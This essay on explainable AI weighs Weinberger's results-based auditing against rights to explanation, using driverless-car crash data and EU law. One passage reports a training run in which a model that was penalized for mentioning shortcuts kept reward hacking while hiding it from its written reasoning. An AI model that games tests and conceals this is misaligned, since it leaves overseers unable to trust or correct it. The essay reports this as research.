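In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain (2022), a law professor who co-founded the Berkman Klein Center, compares relying on answers without explanations to taking out a loan. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and patients benefited from it for almost a century before anyone explained, in 1995, how it works. He thinks such loans are often worth taking, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. But he worries that machine learning lets people take on this debt in every field at once.

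One danger is that a system with a good record may still fail in unusual situations. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for people to notice, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle. An audit using ordinary photographs wouldn't have revealed either failure, and someone who wants to deceive a system will look for inputs that its auditors missed.

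Another danger comes from systems that interact. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers priced the same book about fly genetics with simple rules. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83 percent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's. Together the rules raised the price by about 27 percent a day, and a copy eventually cost more than $1.7 million, even though each rule did what its seller wanted. Something similar could happen among the networked cars in Weinberger's story of the fatal crash, and a regulator might not know which company to order to fix the problem.

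To manage intellectual debt, Zittrain wants a record of where society depends on unexplained answers. He also suggests that companies whose systems are widely used should deposit their data and algorithms where academics can study them. This is compatible with most of Weinberger's proposal, though companies would disclose more than goals and results.

The last step of that scheme, adjusting a system that fails, is the hardest to carry out without explanations. Developers can change the goal, as with the health program, or the threshold for a loan, or they can add training data or keep a car off certain roads. Then they measure again. This trial and error works well when results arrive quickly, as they would for an online shop, but fatal crashes are too rare for it. Suppose self-driving cars caused 5,000 deaths over three trillion miles, or one per 600 million miles. If engineers made a change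 that they hoped would cut deaths by a fifth, they would expect eight deaths over six billion miles instead of ten. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about three, so they couldn't tell whether the change had worked.

Engineers look for the situations in which a car fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known about. With results this detailed, engineers know where to start, even if they don't understand how the model works inside. The results are also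 a partial explanation, because engineers can act on a reason like "it fails at this kind of turn."

Large language models seem to offer an easier way to find out what went wrong, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers.

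*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. Wording about shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. That works out to about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, with the number unmentioned rising from 11 to 46. The run was small and not part of any released model. In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop.

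The episode is awkward for Weinberger because a shortcut meets a target without achieving its purpose. An audit of scores alone could miss this, and the model's reasoning revealed most of the shortcuts until training interfered. But the episode is at least as awkward for people who want the law to demand explanations. A company that must produce acceptable reasons will be tempted to train its models to produce them, and the reasons may then become less truthful. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator could similarly use explanations as evidence without grading systems on how good the explanations sound.

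### Driverless cars in practice

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to a trial of Weinberger's scheme. A federal order requires American operators to report their crashes, including every crash with an alleged injury, so outsiders can check the results without seeing the software. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The 95 percent figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

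This is the company's own analysis, but independent research reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), gives reasons for caution. Nearly half the miles were driven without passengers, so there were fewer people in the cars to hurt, and half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

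Insurance claims are a third measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars. Liability claims depend partly on fault, so a car that other drivers often hit can look better on this measure than in a count of crashes.

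Whether an AI system meets a goal can depend on how the result is measured. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the insurers' institute found a crash rate only 35 percent lower, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. If a legislature required driverless cars to have 80 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, Waymo could pass or fail depending on which crashes the law counted and how it set the human benchmark.

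None of these comparisons measures deaths alone, the goal that Weinberger put first. At 37,000 deaths in a little over three trillion miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a reliable comparison. The comparisons also can't confirm the figures of 5,000 and 12,000 deaths in his talk, because they compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with more explicable cars. Waymo breaks down its data by city, type of crash and type of road user, but to check a constraint like the one in the invented example, an auditor would need to know which groups the victims belonged to.

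Statistical breakdowns like these still help engineers improve the cars. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. Engineers can tell from this which type of crash to investigate next, but not whether their own car braked too sharply or the driver behind was looking at a phone.

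Britain has gone further toward Weinberger's scheme by having its parliament choose the goal. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer. The government must also monitor the vehicles' performance and publish reports.

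The first aim is stricter than the American comparisons, which use an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark. Waymo would easily beat careful drivers if they crashed a third as often as the average (1.26), but would narrowly fail if they crashed a sixth as often (0.63). Nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so a regulator has to estimate the standard before applying it. The second aim covers the roads as a whole and could fail even if each car were very safe, for example if cheap robotaxis drew people off trains and greatly increased traffic.

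As well as regulating by results, the Act provides for inspectors to investigate individual incidents to find out what went wrong and reduce the risk of it happening again, rather than to assign blame.

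## The European right to explanation and compensation without explanation

Crash statistics and accident reports serve the public as a whole, but a person who has been refused a loan or lost a relative wants an explanation of that particular case. European law gives some people a right to one. In the 2018 essay, Weinberger wrote that the GDPR insists on explanations "in every non-trivial case". This considerably overstates the law's scope, which is limited to certain decisions and probably doesn't include his favorite example, the driverless car.

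### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation.

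Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" to the safeguards in Article 22. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a European law, but lawyers usually don't regard them as binding. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require companies that make the kind of automated decisions covered by Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains people's data, and Article 15 applies when people ask for the information.

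Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, point out two limits of these rules. If a bank employee makes the final decision after looking at a score, the decision may not count as "solely" automated, and in 2018 it was unclear how much the employee had to contribute for the rules not to apply. The GDPR also covers only personal data. If a driverless car relying only on data about traffic and road conditions kills a pedestrian, the victim's family may have no claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

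### The dispute over whether a right existed

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, started the debate in 2016 with a paper arguing that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision. A bank could tell every applicant that its system considers income, debts and past payments without telling anyone why it had turned them down. Wachter and colleagues thought Articles 13 to 15 required only the general kind. They also noted that the European Parliament had wanted to put a right to explanation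 in the binding text. The negotiators left it in the recital instead, probably on purpose.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if a person can use it, for instance to contest a decision, and that a general description of a scoring system doesn't help much with that. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are so different. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a sufficiently complete account of it lets people work out how it treated any applicant.

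Bryan Casey, Ashkon Farhangi and Roland Vogl thought the scholars paid too little attention to regulators, who can fine companies up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities told companies to find simple ways of giving people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the algorithm. Casey and colleagues expected this to push companies into auditing their systems, which resembles Weinberger's own proposal.

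Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help many people even if it existed. Few people ask companies for their data, and those who benefit are mostly journalists and insiders. An explanation of one refusal also rarely reveals discrimination, which may be visible only when someone compares many users. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that hardly anyone can use makes it seem that lawmakers have solved the problem. They compared it to online privacy policies, which people accept without reading.

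This is a good objection to relying on individual rights to find biased systems, but it is weaker when the problem is a mistake in one person's file. An audit of 100,000 loans could easily miss a mistyped salary that the applicant would spot at once.

France had already written a clearer right into law in 2016. People can ask French public bodies how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it used and, where appropriate, how much weight each factor had in their case. The law covers decisions that officials make with an algorithm's help, but not decisions by private companies.

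### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU Court of Justice largely ended the dispute on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to suspect a mistake. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU Court what the company had to do.

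The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarizes the answer. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have differed if her personal data had been different. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. A country can't simply exempt trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

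So Selbst and Powles turned out to be closer to the law. The consumer organization BEUC stresses in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court called this a "genuine right to explanation" and tied it to the right to contest a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That ruling made it harder to escape Article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else.

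The GDPR may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus, including changes to Article 22. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop those changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

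### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a second right to explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the organization that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, and the organization has to answer. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

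Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one way, because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output. An employer can't avoid it just by having a manager approve the software's choice. But it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and some uses by police and courts, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The list doesn't include driverless cars. It does include systems that keep road traffic safe, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 excludes them.

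It is unclear when the right begins. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can use the right yet. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators left Article 86 alone when they postponed the other rules. The customer's reading is plausible, but the bank's seems at least as natural.

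The same regulation exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the Act's rules for them began to apply, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

Neither law requires an interpretable model, so a bank can keep a black box if it can give each customer a usable explanation of the decision. But the explanation has to describe the principles "actually applied", which a post-hoc explanation may get wrong, and the Court made no exception for complicated models. Weinberger's worry therefore has some basis, because a lender whose model is too complex to explain accurately and understandably may have to simplify it.

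### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision about someone, such as "with an income of €36,000 you would have been approved". In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed using such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

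Let x be the original application and f(x) the model's score for it. If y′ is the score needed for approval, a program looks for an altered application x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large if the altered application misses the required score, and d measures how much the program changed the application. The program raises λ until the score is close enough. It needs the model's score for each altered application, but not an explanation of how the model arrives at that score.

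Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and owes €12,000. The bank turns her down, and a program finds that it would have approved her with an income of €36,000 or with debts of €7,000. To compare the two changes, the program divides each by how much that quantity typically varies among applicants. If incomes vary by €10,000 and debts by €4,000, the distances are 0.6 and 1.25, so the program reports the income change because its distance is smaller. But she may find it easier to pay off €5,000 than to get a 20 percent raise. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and the mathematically closest one may not be the most useful.

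The statement about income can help her even if she has no hope of a raise. If she really earns €38,000, she now knows the bank has the wrong figure and can send it her payslips.

The bank can also mislead the applicant by choosing which true counterfactual to give her. It could mention her income and omit that a different postal code would also have changed the result. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring several counterfactuals, or by letting applicants choose which details to vary. And if an applicant would have needed twenty small changes to get a loan, she won't learn much from a truthful list of them.

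A counterfactual doesn't justify a decision either. An applicant can learn from one that the bank would have approved her at another address, but not whether it is fair to consider addresses. Still, it gives her something specific to object to. Weinberger later described counterfactuals as a way to check whether a model is biased, so he has little reason to oppose a law that lets applicants receive them.

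### Aunt Ida and no-fault insurance

Weinberger himself proposed compensating individuals through no-fault social insurance. If Aunt Ida dies in a driverless car, the insurance would pay her family without anyone having to prove who or what was to blame.

There is a good argument for this. If the public accepts a system that causes 5,000 deaths a year because it prevents many more, everyone who uses the roads benefits, and it seems unfair to leave the families of the dead to bear the whole loss. Compensating them would be cheap if everyone shared the cost. At $5 million for each death, the total would be $25 billion a year. Spread over three trillion miles of travel, this is less than a cent per mile, or about $100 a year for someone who travels 12,000 miles. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without asking who was at fault, and in return New Zealanders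 largely gave up the right to sue over them.

The scheme would have to charge carmakers according to their crash records. If every company paid the same rate per mile, one whose cars killed twice as many people over the same distance would pay no more than its competitors. Rates based on crash records would fit Weinberger's preference for judging systems by their results.

Britain has a version of this idea in a 2018 law. If a self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victims don't have to wait for the companies to resolve a dispute over the software, but someone still has to find out what happened if the insurer wants its money back.

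The European Union has chosen to make lawsuits easier. Its *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on liability for defective products and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the harm resulted from an obvious malfunction during normal use.

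According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, courts must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under these rules, the difficulty of explaining a black box falls mainly on the manufacturer. If Aunt Ida's car veered off an empty road, her family could probably rely on the obvious malfunction, and a company that couldn't say what its car had done would struggle to defend itself. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep good records, even without a law requiring simpler driving systems. But Ida's family might get nothing if the car wasn't defective, for example if it had no safe way to avoid a truck that suddenly crossed the road. A no-fault scheme would pay them in that case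 too.

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it. Older cars remain under the previous rules, from 1985.

### When money is not enough

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't compensate people just because software unfairly denied them a job or a loan, and a no-fault scheme would have trouble doing so because a wrongful refusal, unlike a death, is hard to identify. Suppose a bank turns down 1,000 people, of whom 400 would have repaid. Nobody can tell which 400, because none of them got a loan. The fund could pay all 1,000, including the 600 whom the bank was right to refuse, or it could examine individual decisions for mistakes, which would mean asking for the reasons that Weinberger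 hoped to do without.

Besides, people in this position usually want the decision changed. An applicant who would have been a good nurse wants the job, and a prisoner wants to go home. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. Rodríguez found that an answer on his form was wrong, but he couldn't show how much it had affected his score because the company kept the weights secret.

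He didn't need an interpretable model, or even the weights. Someone could have corrected the answer and run the program again.

Weinberger could reply that a fresh decision by a human would serve such people better than an explanation. Sometimes it would, and Article 22 already lets people ask for human intervention. But the reviewer will probably look at the same file, and people can't point out what is wrong with it if they don't know what it contains or which parts mattered. BEUC makes a similar point about complaints to regulators. It cites another EU case, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the police, without giving reasons, had kept someone from joining a public demonstration. The Court held that people in that position need enough information to decide whether it is worth going to court.
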